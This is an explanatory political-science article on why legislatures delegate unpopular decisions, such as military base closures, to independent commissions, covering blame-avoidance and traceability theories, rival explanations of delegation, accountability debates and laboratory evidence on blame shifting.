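# Delegating unpopular decisions to independent commissions to avoid blame

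## Why legislators fear blame and what a commission changes

Elected legislators have the power to make law and answer to voters for how they use it, yet they sometimes vote to let someone else decide. The US Congress has let temporary commissions draw up the list of military bases to close, and it has asked another commission to work out what members of Congress should earn. Congress had full authority to settle both questions with an ordinary vote.

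Delegation means that a legislature grants a decision to another body, which may know more or have more time. Another explanation is that legislators delegate an unpopular choice so that voters will hold someone else responsible for the result. Trying to escape responsibility for a loss in this way is usually called blame avoidance, while trying to get voters to hold you responsible for a gain is called credit claiming. Whether a commission helps legislators avoid blame depends on what voters notice, the terms of the law that sets it up, and whose constituents lose.

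### Weaver's argument

Well into the 1980s, most political scientists who studied Congress thought mainly about credit. David Mayhew's 1974 book described credit claiming as one of three activities members pursue to win re-election, along with advertising themselves and taking positions. According to *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), the reasoning is that someone who believes a member "can make pleasing things happen" will want that member to stay in office. If legislators cared only about credit, they should want to make as many decisions as possible, because somebody else would get the thanks for any decision they gave away.

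Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that legislators care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit because voters have a negativity bias: they react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Suppose a bill takes $100 from each of a thousand voters in a district and gives $100 to each of another thousand. If gains and losses moved votes equally, the district's representative could support the bill without a net loss of votes. But if a loss moves votes twice as strongly as a gain (a figure used only for illustration), the bill needs two thousand winners to make up for its thousand losers. With fifteen hundred winners, a representative who supports it loses votes overall, even though the district as a whole is richer.

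Politicians who understand this will work harder to escape blame for losses than to collect thanks for gains. Twight (1991), in *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, quotes Weaver's conclusion that most officeholders seek above all "not to maximize the credit they receive but to minimize blame." He expected the pull to be strong where a policy has high costs for one group of a politician's constituents and high benefits for another, since any vote will then hurt someone. He also expected it to vary with the politician's aversion to risk, the desire for re-election, and the number of parties or candidates in the race. (That last condition presumably matters because in a two-way race an angry voter has only one other place to go.)

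In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), a later paper for the Washington think tank Brookings, Weaver noted that people are more sensitive to losses than to equivalent gains, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named loss aversion. He also noted that people pay more attention to negative information than to positive. Both tendencies work against a politician who imposes losses, because the voters who lose feel more strongly than those who gain as much, and an opponent who publicizes the losses gets more attention than a politician who publicizes the gains.

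Weaver describes several strategies that follow from this. The most thorough is agenda limitation, or keeping the painful choice from coming to a vote at all. If that fails, a politician can find a scapegoat, "jump on the bandwagon" by deserting an unpopular position for whatever the public prefers, or "pass the buck" by making someone else decide. Politicians can also redefine the issue so that losses are harder to see, "throw good money after bad" by paying to spare the losers, or "circle the wagons" by taking a decision together so that the blame is spread among them. In the strategy Weaver calls "stop me before I kill again", politicians give up their own discretion, even when it offers them chances to claim credit. For example, they can adopt a formula that adjusts a programme automatically once a deficit passes some trigger, unless Congress votes to stop it.

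Handing a decision to a commission is passing the buck. The Brookings paper makes this connection, describing temporary commissions as places where negotiators can reach a deal behind closed doors without defending partisan positions. Unlike a scapegoat, who takes the blame for a decision somebody else already made, a commission makes the decision itself, so the politician can truthfully deny having made it. But the politician did vote to create the commission, and voters who know that may not be impressed by the denial.

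Twight, an economist, argued that politicians sometimes put claiming credit ahead of avoiding blame, depending on how much the losers can see and how much each of them loses. A loss can be very large in total but too small per person to make anyone act. Her example is consumers, who pay for barriers to international trade but seldom take political action against them. Politicians can then openly claim credit with the winners and have little to fear from the losers. In her main case, asbestos, the US government chiefly promoted the industry well into the 1970s, although people had known of the dangers since at least the mid-1930s. On her model, legislators start to avoid blame only when they can no longer hide the harm from the general public. Until then they can obscure it, for example by giving a statute a misleading name or burying a provision in a politically safe bill.

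This seems right, and it narrows Weaver's argument more than refutes it. Negativity bias hurts a politician only when voters notice a loss and blame someone for it.

### Traceability

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold uses the term "traceability" for how easily a voter can follow a loss back to something an identifiable legislator did. To blame her representative, a voter has to notice the loss, connect it to something the government did, and then connect the government's action to a visible act of the representative. *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010), a reader's notes on the book, gives roll-call votes and committee work as examples of such acts.

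A driver notices at once when she starts paying more for fuel, but she may blame the oil companies when the real cause is a new tax. Even if she knows about the tax, she may not be able to tell how her representative voted if it passed inside a huge budget bill without a recorded vote. Either gap in her knowledge is enough to protect the representative from blame.

Most voters would not follow this chain far without help. *Credit Claiming and Accountability*, citing Arnold, explains that members publicise their good works tirelessly because most people would otherwise lack the awareness to trace a policy back to their own representative. Nobody in office publicises a loss in the same way, but an opponent might.

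Some evidence suggests that the links matter to voters. Hamel's *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* compares two American employment programmes of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid its workers directly, while the Public Works Administration subsidised jobs with private employers. Only the programme that hired directly won votes. The comparison tests just part of Arnold's chain, because it concerns gains rather than losses, and government as a whole rather than individual legislators.

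A commission mainly weakens the last link. Voters still feel the loss and may see clearly that the government caused it, but no roll call shows their representative choosing it. This does little to protect legislators from voters who follow a cruder rule that Arnold also described. These voters ask whether conditions are getting better or worse and reward or punish the party in power accordingly (usually the president's party, when the two parties share control). They don't need to trace the loss to their own representative, so if they dislike what has happened, the commission gives them no particular reason to spare the governing party.

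### What kind of commission

The word "commission" covers bodies with very different powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines a congressional commission as an independent body of several members that Congress establishes for a limited time. It advises or commemorates, reports to Congress, and has at least some members appointed by members of Congress. Congress has created more than 170 such commissions since 1989. Some organise anniversaries, but most study a problem or investigate an event, as the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 did.

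An advisory commission studies a problem and recommends changes, but its proposals have no effect until the legislature enacts them. It protects legislators from blame only partly, because enacting a proposal takes a vote that voters could trace to them. Members do get some cover, since they can point to a respected and often bipartisan panel that recommended the change.

Ordinary regulatory agencies, some of which are also called commissions, work differently. Congress gives such an agency lasting authority to make rules in a field such as broadcasting. Legislators do complain about those rules, but the agency's job is to run a policy, and it would exist whether or not any one decision was painful.

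A binding commission has a single task, like an advisory commission, but it also has the power to decide. Its decision takes effect unless the legislature acts to stop it. The base-closure commissions worked this way. They fit a little awkwardly into a definition that makes commissions advisory, because they formally only made recommendations but the law gave those recommendations force by default.

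An advisory commission's proposal fails if the legislature does nothing, so legislators who support it have to vote for it. When a commission's decisions are binding, they take effect unless the legislature acts to stop them, so legislators can let one through without a roll call recording their support.

A legislature blocks a binding commission's decision by passing a resolution of disapproval. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) gives a clear example. Once the president had accepted and forwarded a list of bases, Congress had 45 days to reject it, or the Defense Department had to begin closing them. According to the report, the law prescribes even the resolution's wording, a single statement of disapproval with a blank for the date, so members cannot add an exception for a base in their own district.

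The ban on exceptions is called a package rule, and it requires the legislature to accept or reject a list whole, without amendment. Suppose a commission proposes to close forty post offices, each in a different district. If members could amend the list, each of the forty affected members would try to remove the office in their own district, and they could trade support for one another's amendments. The list would shrink towards nothing, even if nearly every member thought that some post offices ought to close. Under a package rule, a member can save a local office only if the legislature rejects the whole list.

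The post offices are an example of what political scientists call a collective dilemma, in which each legislator's rational choice produces a result that none of them wants. The Congressional Research Service gives five reasons for creating a commission. One is to solve such dilemmas by letting members jointly limit their own choices. The others are to gain expertise, work around the boundaries between congressional committees, provide a private setting for compromise, and publicize a neglected subject. Avoiding blame is mentioned under two of the five reasons, though it is not listed separately. The base-closure procedure, the main example of members limiting their own choices, also helped shield them from complaints about lost bases. Commissioners help to build consensus, and because they often hold no elected office, they may be better able to suggest unpopular but arguably necessary policies.

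Critics object that commissioners, who never face an election and may meet in private, make choices that voters ought to control. They also accuse legislators of abdicating responsibility to avoid blame. Members take credit for addressing a controversial subject without taking a position on it, then embrace the commission's work if it proves popular and disown it if it does not. Critics also consider commissions wasteful, since one can cost anything from several hundred thousand dollars to over $10 million and Congress is usually free to ignore its work. It is hard to make all of these objections to the same commission, because one that Congress can ignore takes little control away from elected members.

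### Effect and motive

People who write about blame avoidance often conflate the claim that delegation reduces blame, which is about how voters behave, with the claim that legislators delegate for that reason, which is about what legislators want. The Congressional Research Service makes the first claim when it states that the base-closure procedure helped protect members from the charge that they had failed to save a local base. Within two pages of that statement, it also reports a version of the second claim, the critics' view that legislators may create commissions specifically to avoid blame.

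Whether legislators delegate to avoid blame is a separate question from whether delegating protects them from it. Congress might appoint a commission purely for its expertise and find that voters direct their anger elsewhere. Legislators might also delegate in the hope of escaping blame and find that voters blame them anyway.

That second possibility is plausible. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, an undated preprint, describes two survey experiments that tested how traceability and other features of a policy affect the preferences of legislators and the public. Traceability affected the preferences of political elites but not those of voters. This supports the idea that politicians worry about the chain Arnold described. It is weaker evidence that voters ignore the chain, because a voter can be indifferent to traceability in a survey and still be furious, two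 years later, with whoever voted for a policy that eliminated her job.

Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that elected executives who claimed blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. Their survey experiments concern how executives present themselves, not how legislatures set up commissions beforehand. Still, the result is a reason not to infer that deflecting blame works from the fact that politicians keep trying it. And if voters do blame a legislature less after it delegates, that does not show that it delegated to avoid blame, because members who wanted only expert advice would also be blamed less.

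## The theory of shifting responsibility and its rivals

Legislators who delegate a decision can avoid some of the blame for it but can also lose some of the credit, and whether they benefit depends on how much of each they still receive. The political scientist Morris Fiorina took up this problem in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1982), while asking why Congress often regulates through an agency when it could write a law and leave the courts to enforce it.

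Fiorina pointed out that many politicians of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries did not see agencies as the natural way to regulate, though they seem so now. He collected several possible reasons why legislators choose them. Legislators may believe that administrators do the job better, or hold an ideology that favours giving administrators power. They may also be uncertain how regulation will turn out, or want to avoid the political and other disadvantages of regulating directly. Fiorina was exploring these ideas and drew no firm conclusions.

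### Credit and blame as arithmetic

Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson (1982), in *A Theory of Legislative Delegation*, set out the argument about political credit and blame. They imagine a member of Congress who knows exactly whom a regulation will help and hurt, and who must choose whether the courts or an agency will enforce it. If the courts enforce a specific statute, the member gets all the approval of those who gain and all the disapproval of those who lose. If an agency is in charge, it takes some of the credit and some of the blame. The member will prefer the agency if it would take most of the blame, and the statute if the agency would mostly take credit.

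Aranson and colleagues use no algebra, so the letters that follow are a translation of their account and not their own notation. Let B be the credit a legislator would get for imposing a policy directly, and C the blame. Acting directly is then worth B − C. After delegating, a share b of the credit and a share c of the blame still reach the legislator, so delegating is worth bB − cC. Delegating beats acting directly when

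bB − cC > B − C, which is the same as (1 − c)C > (1 − b)B.

In the second version, the left side is the blame the legislator sheds and the right side is the credit the legislator gives up.

Whether delegation pays off depends heavily on c, as a hypothetical example shows. If B = 10 and C = 14, acting directly yields −4, so a legislator who could not delegate would do nothing, which yields 0. With b = 0.6 and c = 0.3, delegating yields 6 − 4.2 = +1.8, so the legislator gains from a policy they would never have voted for openly. If c is 0.9 instead, delegating yields 6 − 12.6 = −6.6, which is worse than even acting directly, because the legislator gives up 4 points of credit to avoid 1.4 points of blame.

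The policy in this example does not have to be wasteful. If constituents gain and lose equal amounts but react 1.4 times as strongly to losses, negativity bias alone makes B 10 and C 14.

With the other numbers unchanged, delegating beats acting directly when c is below about 0.71, but it beats doing nothing only when c is below about 0.43. Between those values, as when a legislator expects half the blame to come back, doing nothing is the best choice and delegating is second best. This changes if voters punish inaction too. If doing nothing during a crisis is worth −3, then delegating with c at 0.5 is the best choice, though it still yields −1.

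If credit and blame shift equally, delegating an unpopular policy reduces the loss but cannot turn it into a gain. When b and c are both one half, for example, delegating yields −2, which is half the loss from acting directly. Delegation can therefore make an unpopular policy produce a net gain only if blame shifts more easily than credit does.

Aranson and colleagues explain why delegating might benefit legislators. A concentrated, well-organised group can find out where its benefits come from, so it still credits Congress after Congress delegates. The rest of the electorate bears the costs in small amounts, knows less about them, and directs some of its anger at the agency. Congress therefore keeps much of the credit (b is high) and little of the blame (c is low). If the beneficiaries are scattered and the losers are concentrated and organised, the same reasoning implies that legislators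 should prefer precise statutes. Base closures fit this version of the theory badly, because Congress delegated them to a commission even though the losers were few and very well informed.

The theory also implies that legislators should directly enact a policy that helps most districts, because they should want full credit for it. Aranson and colleagues quote Fiorina's remark that widespread congressional support for an agency should make people "suspicious about the scope of the anticipated benefits".

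Legislators may also benefit from an agency by denouncing it and by stepping in for constituents who have trouble with it. Fiorina thought this might give members a perverse incentive to let regulation impose costs, since each complaint is a chance to do a favour. Stephenson (2006), in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, adds that voters can rarely tell what one member contributed to a statute, but can easily see that their representative got an agency to back down. A temporary commission presumably offers fewer of these opportunities, because it dissolves after making its decision.

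All of this assumes that legislators know who will gain and lose. Aranson and colleagues think they often don't, since most agencies begin in a conflict between several groups, such as truckers and railroads. They therefore adapt another of Fiorina's ideas and treat delegation as a lottery. In their example, Congress must limit a pollutant to somewhere between 0 and 20 parts per billion, and nobody knows which limit an agency would pick. To use invented numbers, suppose a legislator allied with industry values the loosest limit at 100 points, the middle one at 30 and the strictest at 0. An even chance of either extreme is worth 50 points to this legislator, more than the 30 from a certain compromise. An environmentalist with the opposite preferences would also take the gamble, so both vote to leave the decision to the agency.

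Something like this happened in the debates over the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which created a commission to regulate the railways. One representative complained that some members would vote for a phrase because it meant one thing, and others because it meant the opposite. The lottery theory's weak point is that it depends on legislators liking risk, while economists usually assume that people dislike it. Aranson and colleagues answer that people with intense preferences may be an exception. Stephenson reports that critics immediately attacked Fiorina's own assumption about risk, and that Fiorina abandoned it in a later article.

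### Blame for delegating

Voters could still blame their representative for voting to create the agency or commission, and a challenger could tell them what that vote led to. If every voter reasoned this way, c would equal 1 and delegating would not reduce the representative's blame.

Aranson and colleagues reply to this objection that such challengers will be rare. Most voters do not notice small changes in their own welfare, and a candidate who promises a small benefit to everybody has trouble winning strong support from anybody. Occasionally an issue does attract wide attention, but afterwards legislators go back to shifting responsibility. This reply is good for a regulation that adds a few cents to a price but poor for a loss that voters feel at once, because a challenger who explains that loss has a large audience.

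Their reply relies on inattentive voters. In *Delegation and accountability*, Fox and Jordan (2011) reach a similar result from a formal model of elections in which a legislator can set policy or delegate it to an expert bureaucrat. The legislator weighs the resulting policy and the effect on re-election. Fox and Jordan identify conditions under which delegating gives politicians "plausible deniability" that they lack when they decide for themselves.

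A much simpler example than theirs shows how legislators can keep deniability even when voters pay attention. Suppose 60 of every 100 legislators are faithful to their voters and 40 secretly serve a lobby. On a very technical subject, all 60 faithful legislators delegate because an expert knows more than they do. The other 40 also delegate, hoping the expert will favour the lobby. A voter would know her representative served the lobby if he voted openly for its policy, but when he delegates, she still puts the chance that he is faithful at 60 percent.

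On a simple subject, perhaps only 20 of the faithful legislators would bother to delegate, while the 40 who serve the lobby still would. Only 20 of the 60 who delegate would then be faithful, so the voter's estimate of the chance that her representative is faithful falls to one in three. She has good reason to vote him out for delegating, whatever the expert decides.

Delegation therefore seems to protect legislators from blame only when there is an honest reason to delegate. A legislator who wants to avoid blame does better when expertise is a believable excuse, though writers often present expertise and blame avoidance as competing explanations. The example also suggests why, as Fox and Jordan conclude, voters are sometimes better off when legislators have less freedom to delegate. Voters lose some of the expert's knowledge but see votes that reveal whom their representatives serve.

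*Plausible deniability* (Strayhorn, 2019) applies related reasoning to corruption. In the model, politicians can act corruptly themselves or through agents, but some agents are corrupt on their own initiative. Voters who discover wrongdoing therefore cannot be sure that the politician was behind it, and can reasonably re-elect him.

In these models, blame shifts to an agent only if the agent plausibly made a choice of its own. Real people may require less. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability* (Hill 2015) describes experiments in which people shifted blame even to agents who were effectively powerless.

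### Other reasons to delegate

If voters saw through every attempt to shift responsibility, so that b and c both equalled 1, legislators would have no reason to delegate to avoid blame, but under several other theories they would still have reasons to delegate.

The most familiar rival explanation is expertise. Legislators cannot know enough about drug trials or bridge loads to write good rules, so they hire people who do. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe delegation as an effective substitute for acquiring expertise, but with the danger that experts use their knowledge to take control of policy. If expertise is the main motive, legislators should delegate complex decisions, even those that would win them votes, and keep simple ones, even those that are painful. Choosing between two equally suitable towns for a new prison takes little expertise, so a legislature that hands that choice to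 a commission probably has another motive.

The need for expertise explains only part of why legislators delegate. Stiglitz, in *Delegating for Trust*, asks why Congress does not invest in its own capacity if it lacks knowledge. Aranson and colleagues argue that members of Congress tolerate tedious detail in casework for constituents, so a dislike of detail cannot explain why they give up lawmaking. Stephenson observes that many decisions ultimately depend on a choice of values, on which specialists have no special authority.

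Legislators may also delegate to commit themselves, or their successors, to a policy. A government might want low inflation but expect to be tempted to stimulate the economy just before an election. Handing control of interest rates to an independent central bank removes the temptation. A majority that expects to lose power has a similar motive, since an independent body can protect its policy from the next majority. Stephenson notes that this can make courts more attractive than agencies, because presidents and later legislatures have less influence over judges.

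The commitment theory differs from blame avoidance on how much power legislators should keep. To make a commitment believable, legislators have to give up the power to appoint, instruct or overrule the body they have created. Long terms, secure budgets and high barriers to reversal also help. A legislator who only wants to avoid blame doesn't need to give up this power, and the ideal delegate would look independent to voters while still taking instructions in private.

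*The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) compares Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Writing detailed law takes legislators' time, and the committees that write it trade favours with one another. Delegating reduces these problems but lets the executive branch pursue its own aims. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that Congress delegates up to the point where the political drawbacks of delegating balance those of writing the law itself.

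The danger in delegating is what political scientists call bureaucratic drift. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the House wants a policy of 40, the Senate 60 and the president 80, and they agree on a law that sets it at 60. An agency that prefers 90 can move the policy to 80 and keep it there, because the president will veto any bill that moves it back down (unless two-thirds of each house votes to override him). Congress can prevent this by narrowing the agency's choices in the original law. Epstein and O'Halloran give the example of a statute that lets officials set agricultural price supports, but only between 60 and 90 percent of a benchmark. Legislators often keep controls of this kind. In Epstein and O'Halloran's data, 55 percent of the 257 important postwar laws contained reporting requirements.

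This theory predicts that Congress will delegate more when a subject is complex, when the responsible committee is out of step with the rest of the chamber, and when the president shares the majority's preferences. The expertise theory also predicts the first, and blame avoidance has little bearing on the second.

The two theories conflict over how divided government affects delegation. If Congress worries mainly about what the executive will do with its power, it should delegate less when the other party holds the presidency. If it worries mainly about blame, it has good reason to delegate to an opposing president, who will take the blame for whatever goes wrong. Aranson and colleagues argue that members of Congress wanted to escape blame both for inflation and for imposing the Nixon administration's wage and price controls. This strategy, they argue, is especially attractive when different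 parties control Congress and the White House. The conflict is probably milder for an independent commission, because voters are less likely to see its decisions as the president's.

Some cases fit both theories equally well. Epstein and O'Halloran explain the delegation of airline safety partly by its technical difficulty and partly by its politics, since politicians get little credit when planes land safely and intense scrutiny when one crashes. Blame avoidance alone would predict the same delegation. Tax policy is more useful for distinguishing the theories. Congress writes it in great detail, although taxpayers resent the rates, because members value the power to grant special breaks to organised groups. If avoiding blame were all that mattered, Congress might keep control of the breaks but delegate at least the setting of rates.

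The last rival theory is that legislators delegate to escape a collective dilemma, like the one over closing post offices. Spending can produce the same problem. In a country with 100 districts of equal size that share all costs equally, each district could have a federal project that costs $100 million and is worth $60 million to its residents. A member who insists on a local project gains $60 million for the district and adds only $1 million to its tax bill, so every member insists on one. Each district then receives $60 million in benefits and pays $100 million in taxes. All the districts would be better off with no projects, but no member gains by giving up a project alone.

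Epstein and O'Halloran argue that Congress delegates in areas where its own procedures produce this sort of waste, including spending on local projects, base closings and trade. Their most spectacular example of trading favours is the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. Four years later, Congress passed a law that let the president change tariffs Congress had set.

Delegating to escape a collective dilemma changes the decision itself, whereas avoiding blame only requires changing who appears responsible for it. Legislators in the example would therefore want a commission to cancel the projects even if voters held them fully responsible for every cancellation, and they could boast about the taxes they had saved. But the dilemma arises only when members each want to protect local interests, so unlike blame avoidance, it gives them no reason to delegate a single painful choice that affects every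 district alike.

Stephenson doesn't treat the explanations he surveys as mutually exclusive, and says he is agnostic about their relative importance. That seems sensible, because a member could want a commission because its experts know more, it ends the trading of favours, and it might take some of the blame. The theories are easier to tell apart when they lead to different choices, as they do with a simple but painful decision or a president from the opposing party.

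### Does delegation destroy accountability?

If legislators can escape blame by delegating, voters lose one way of controlling them. In *Delegation and Democracy*, the law professor Schoenbrod (1999) accuses Congress of escaping blame in this way. Under the US Constitution, a new law needs a majority in both houses, and one-fifth of the members present can demand a recorded vote, so voters can find out whom to blame. Schoenbrod argues that members avoid this blame by enacting popular goals and leaving an agency to impose the duties needed to achieve them. They can then help constituents who complain about the agency, and can even help both sides of the same dispute, because nobody publishes a record of casework.

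Schoenbrod's main example is the Clean Air Act of 1970. It passed almost unanimously because nearly every member could vote for clean air and leave an agency to work out who would have to pay for it. One of the few provisions members fought over was a rule Congress set itself, which required makers of new cars to cut three pollutants by 90 percent. Schoenbrod wants Congress to vote on rules like this one. If a bill limits how many pounds of sulphur a factory may emit per ton of product, any member can propose a different number, and local newspapers can report how each representative voted. He thinks delegation can lead to too little regulation as well as too much. He is convinced that Congress would have acted against leaded petrol years earlier if it had not been able to leave the problem to the Environmental Protection Agency.

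Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar whom Schoenbrod quotes at length, replied that voters choose representatives for their general outlook, such as being pro-labour or pro-business, and can learn that outlook without detailed statutes. He added that voters don't read statutes, and that members of Congress describe even detailed ones selectively, including the Clean Air Act, which runs to hundreds of pages, and the federal budget, which is full of specific figures. Schoenbrod answers that a long statute can still delegate the decisions that matter, and that public fights over amendments inform voters even if they never read the text. He says the budget is a special case because borrowing shifts the cost onto people who cannot yet complain.

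Mashaw also argued that voters can hold legislators accountable for delegating, which is another form of the objection to Fiorina's theory. Schoenbrod replies that voters rarely get to choose between a candidate who delegates and one who does not, and that people care more about what a bill does for them than about how Congress passed it. Before the 1970 act, the public was outraged that Congress had delegated authority over air pollution so broadly. Congress promised to make the hard choices itself but delegated again, and in his view it easily avoided blame.

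Finally, Mashaw pointed to the president, who is elected and can make agencies respond to changes in public opinion. Schoenbrod thinks this accountability is weak, because a presidential election depends on too many issues for one regulation to matter much. In a single district, by contrast, a local issue that moves 5 percent of voters from the incumbent to the challenger changes the margin by 10 points.

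Schoenbrod seems right that voters would learn more from a recorded vote on a specific rule than from a vote for clean air. His evidence that delegation protects legislators from blame is weaker. He points to the Congressional Review Act, which created a fast procedure for Congress to vote down new regulations. In the act's first eighteen months, agencies issued thousands of regulations, and the Senate voted on one and the House on none. He argues that members would be less reluctant to use this procedure if delegating did not spare them blame. But their reluctance is only evidence of how they expect voters to react, which may differ from how voters would react.

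Two other critics object to the framework of Schoenbrod's argument. Dan Kahan, as summarized by Schoenbrod, his opponent, contends that democracy is a meaningless concept. If Kahan is right, the charge that delegation harms democracy is also meaningless, but it could still be true that voters can't tell who imposed a loss on them. Peter Schuck regards delegation as a policy choice that Congress is entitled to make.

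In *The Accountable Bureaucrat*, Bernstein and Rodríguez conclude from interviews with officials in many agencies that everyday administrative practices and relationships create a form of accountability that elections and judicial review alone cannot achieve. Their argument probably applies better to permanent agencies than to temporary commissions, which have less time to build such relationships and may no longer exist when people feel the effects of their decisions.

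Critics of delegation often want courts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine, the principle that Congress may not give its lawmaking power to anyone else. Aranson and colleagues favour reviving it because members who had to write the details themselves would have less time to hand out benefits to organised groups. Epstein and O'Halloran expect the opposite, because decisions would go back to the committees that trade favours. They cite an observation that the Smoot-Hawley tariff was specific enough to satisfy the most dedicated opponent of delegation. Schuck, quoted by Stephenson, worries that a revived doctrine would "radically increase judicial power". Federal judges, whom voters cannot remove, would decide which laws were too vague to stand.

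## Evidence that delegation reduces blame and that legislators seek this

Economists have measured something like c, the share of the blame a legislator still receives after delegating a decision. They used laboratory games in which people who lost money could punish whoever they held responsible.

### Punishing the person who delegates

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four, and each group had 20 points to divide. One student, the decider, could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair split that gave 9 points each to the decider and a second student and 1 point each to the other two, the receivers. The decider could also make the second student choose. The receivers had no say in the split, but one of them, picked at random, could spend 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the rest of the group, in any combination.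 Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, or about $2.40 at the time.

In the main version, which 144 students played once, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from deciders who chose the unfair split themselves. When the decider delegated and the second student chose that split, receivers took an average of 1.31 points from the decider and 3.96 from the second student. Deciders who delegated therefore received about 31 percent of the punishment given to those who chose the unfair split themselves, so c is 0.31.

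Delegating also earned the decider the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly and 4.80 for choosing the fair one. Of the students who were given the choice, 40 percent picked the unfair split, which left the decider with 9 points less the 1.31 that receivers took away. The other 60 percent picked the fair split, which left the decider with 5 points less the 0.24 that receivers took.

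Some of this leniency is reasonable, because a decider who delegated had left a good chance of a fair result. But receivers were less lenient when Bartling and Fischbacher replaced the second student with a computerised die that had the same 40 percent chance of being unfair. They took 2.98 points from the decider after an unfair roll, compared with 4.64 after an unfair choice the decider made directly. That is a c of 0.64, about twice as high as with the student. Delegating to a person who could have chosen otherwise seems to reduce blame more than delegating to chance. If this carries over to politics, a commission should protect legislators better than an automatic formula would, though a formula differs from a die because legislators write it themselves.

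When 96 students played the game ten times in changing groups, receivers punished delegation no more harshly in the later rounds than in the early ones. Deciders delegated more often as they gained experience, with the share who did so rising from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

To explain who gets punished, Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people hold each player responsible in proportion to how much that player's action raised the chance of the bad result. In the main version, the chance of an unfair split was about 39 percent before anyone moved. The decider's choice to delegate raised it to 40 percent, and the second student's unfair choice raised it to 100. By this measure, the decider is responsible for about 1 of the 61 percentage points, or roughly 2 percent. The measure accounted for 42 percent of the variation in punishment across the one-off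 games, compared with 21 percent for a measure based only on how unequal the result was and 29 percent for one based on how unkind each player's intentions were. Still, receivers aimed about a quarter of their punishment at the decider, far more than 2 percent, so they evidently held delegating itself partly against the decider.

### Delegates who cannot help

Unlike the second student in Zurich, a commission that Congress has told to cut something cannot choose to cut nothing. An experiment that Regine Oexl reported in her doctoral thesis, and published with Zachary Grossman in 2013, comes closer to the commission's situation. The decider could split $20 fairly among four people, at $5 each, or choose one of two unfair splits. Both unfair splits gave $9 each to the decider and an intermediary, and they differed only in which of the two receivers got $2 and which got nothing. If the decider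 delegated, the intermediary had to pick one of the unfair splits, so anyone could see that delegating ruled out the fair one.

Delegating still reduced the decider's punishment. Receivers took $2.58 on average from deciders who chose an unfair split directly and $1.92 from those who delegated, while the amount they took from the intermediary rose from $0.95 to $1.72. In a second version, the intermediary only pressed a button that made a computer pick one of the unfair splits at random. Delegating reduced the decider's punishment by a similar amount, from $2.17 to $1.64, though the sample was small and the drop was significant in only one of the two statistical tests. The intermediary's punishment hardly changed, so receivers shifted blame to the intermediary only when the intermediary chose which of them to hurt more.

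These results fit poorly with Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility. Receivers punished the intermediary even though an unfair split was certain once the decider had delegated. The intermediary could not make that split any more likely, so by this measure the intermediary bore no responsibility.

These results are also less encouraging for a legislator than the Zurich results, because c rises from 0.31 to about 0.74. In the earlier hypothetical example, where a legislator who delegated kept 60 percent of the credit, a c of 0.31 would make an unpopular policy worth passing, but a c of 0.74 would make delegating slightly worse than an open vote. Delegating was still profitable in the laboratory at 0.74 because the decider gave up nothing and collected the full $9. Bartling and Fischbacher measured only punishment. They left it to others to study whether people also withhold rewards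 from someone who delegates, which matters to legislators who want credit as well as protection from blame.

These games also differ from elections in that receivers could punish the delegate, whereas voters cannot vote a commissioner out. Angry voters might therefore punish the legislator, the only target available to them. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which an observer could punish only the decider. The decider could share $10 with a recipient or take some or all of it from an intermediary, who then had to share whatever was left. Deciders who took the whole $10 through the intermediary, so that the recipient was sure to get nothing, were still punished less than those who kept the money themselves. Acting indirectly therefore seems to reduce blame even when nobody else can be punished.

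Hill's more basic objection to all of these games is that nobody had established that the players considered an unequal split wrong, or that taking money from someone is the same as blaming them. He notes that the economist Sanjiv Erat tried to solve this problem by having players deceive each other, but deception can be justified too. Hill gave people short descriptions of a legislature delegating to an administrative agency and asked them directly how blameworthy each side was. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through an agency than when it produced the same result itself, even when the agency had no effective power to change the outcome. Of these experiments, Hill's most directly tests whether legislators can reduce blame by delegating while keeping control. It suggests they can, at least among people who read about the arrangement once and have no stake in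 it.

Involving someone else can also backfire. *Shifting Blame?* reports an experiment on delivering bad news in which receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced an unfair split and blame could be shifted. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers tended to explain why the split was necessary, and receivers seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to avoid responsibility. The spokesperson had not made the decision, so this is weak evidence about commissions, which do make decisions. But it gives some reason to doubt that a go-between always reduces blame when people suspect that is its purpose.

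### Potholes and presidents

Experiments on real public services have had more mixed results. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, asked 1,000 people online about English local politicians and badly maintained streets. They told one group nothing about who ran the service. They told the others that politicians helped to manage it, that politicians had delegated it to a unit inside the council, or that a private firm did the work under contract.

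People who read that politicians were involved in managing the service blamed them more than people who received no information. People who read about the internal unit blamed politicians less than those who read about politicians' involvement. Reading about the private contract made no detectable difference compared with either reading about politicians' involvement or receiving no information, although theories of blame predict that contracting out should protect politicians.

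Delegating reduces blame if the politician would otherwise be seen running the service. But much of the extra blame came from telling people that politicians were involved at all, and a politician could avoid that blame by not drawing attention to their involvement. This fits Arnold's account of traceability and suggests that delegation is most useful for decisions that legislators would otherwise have to make in public.

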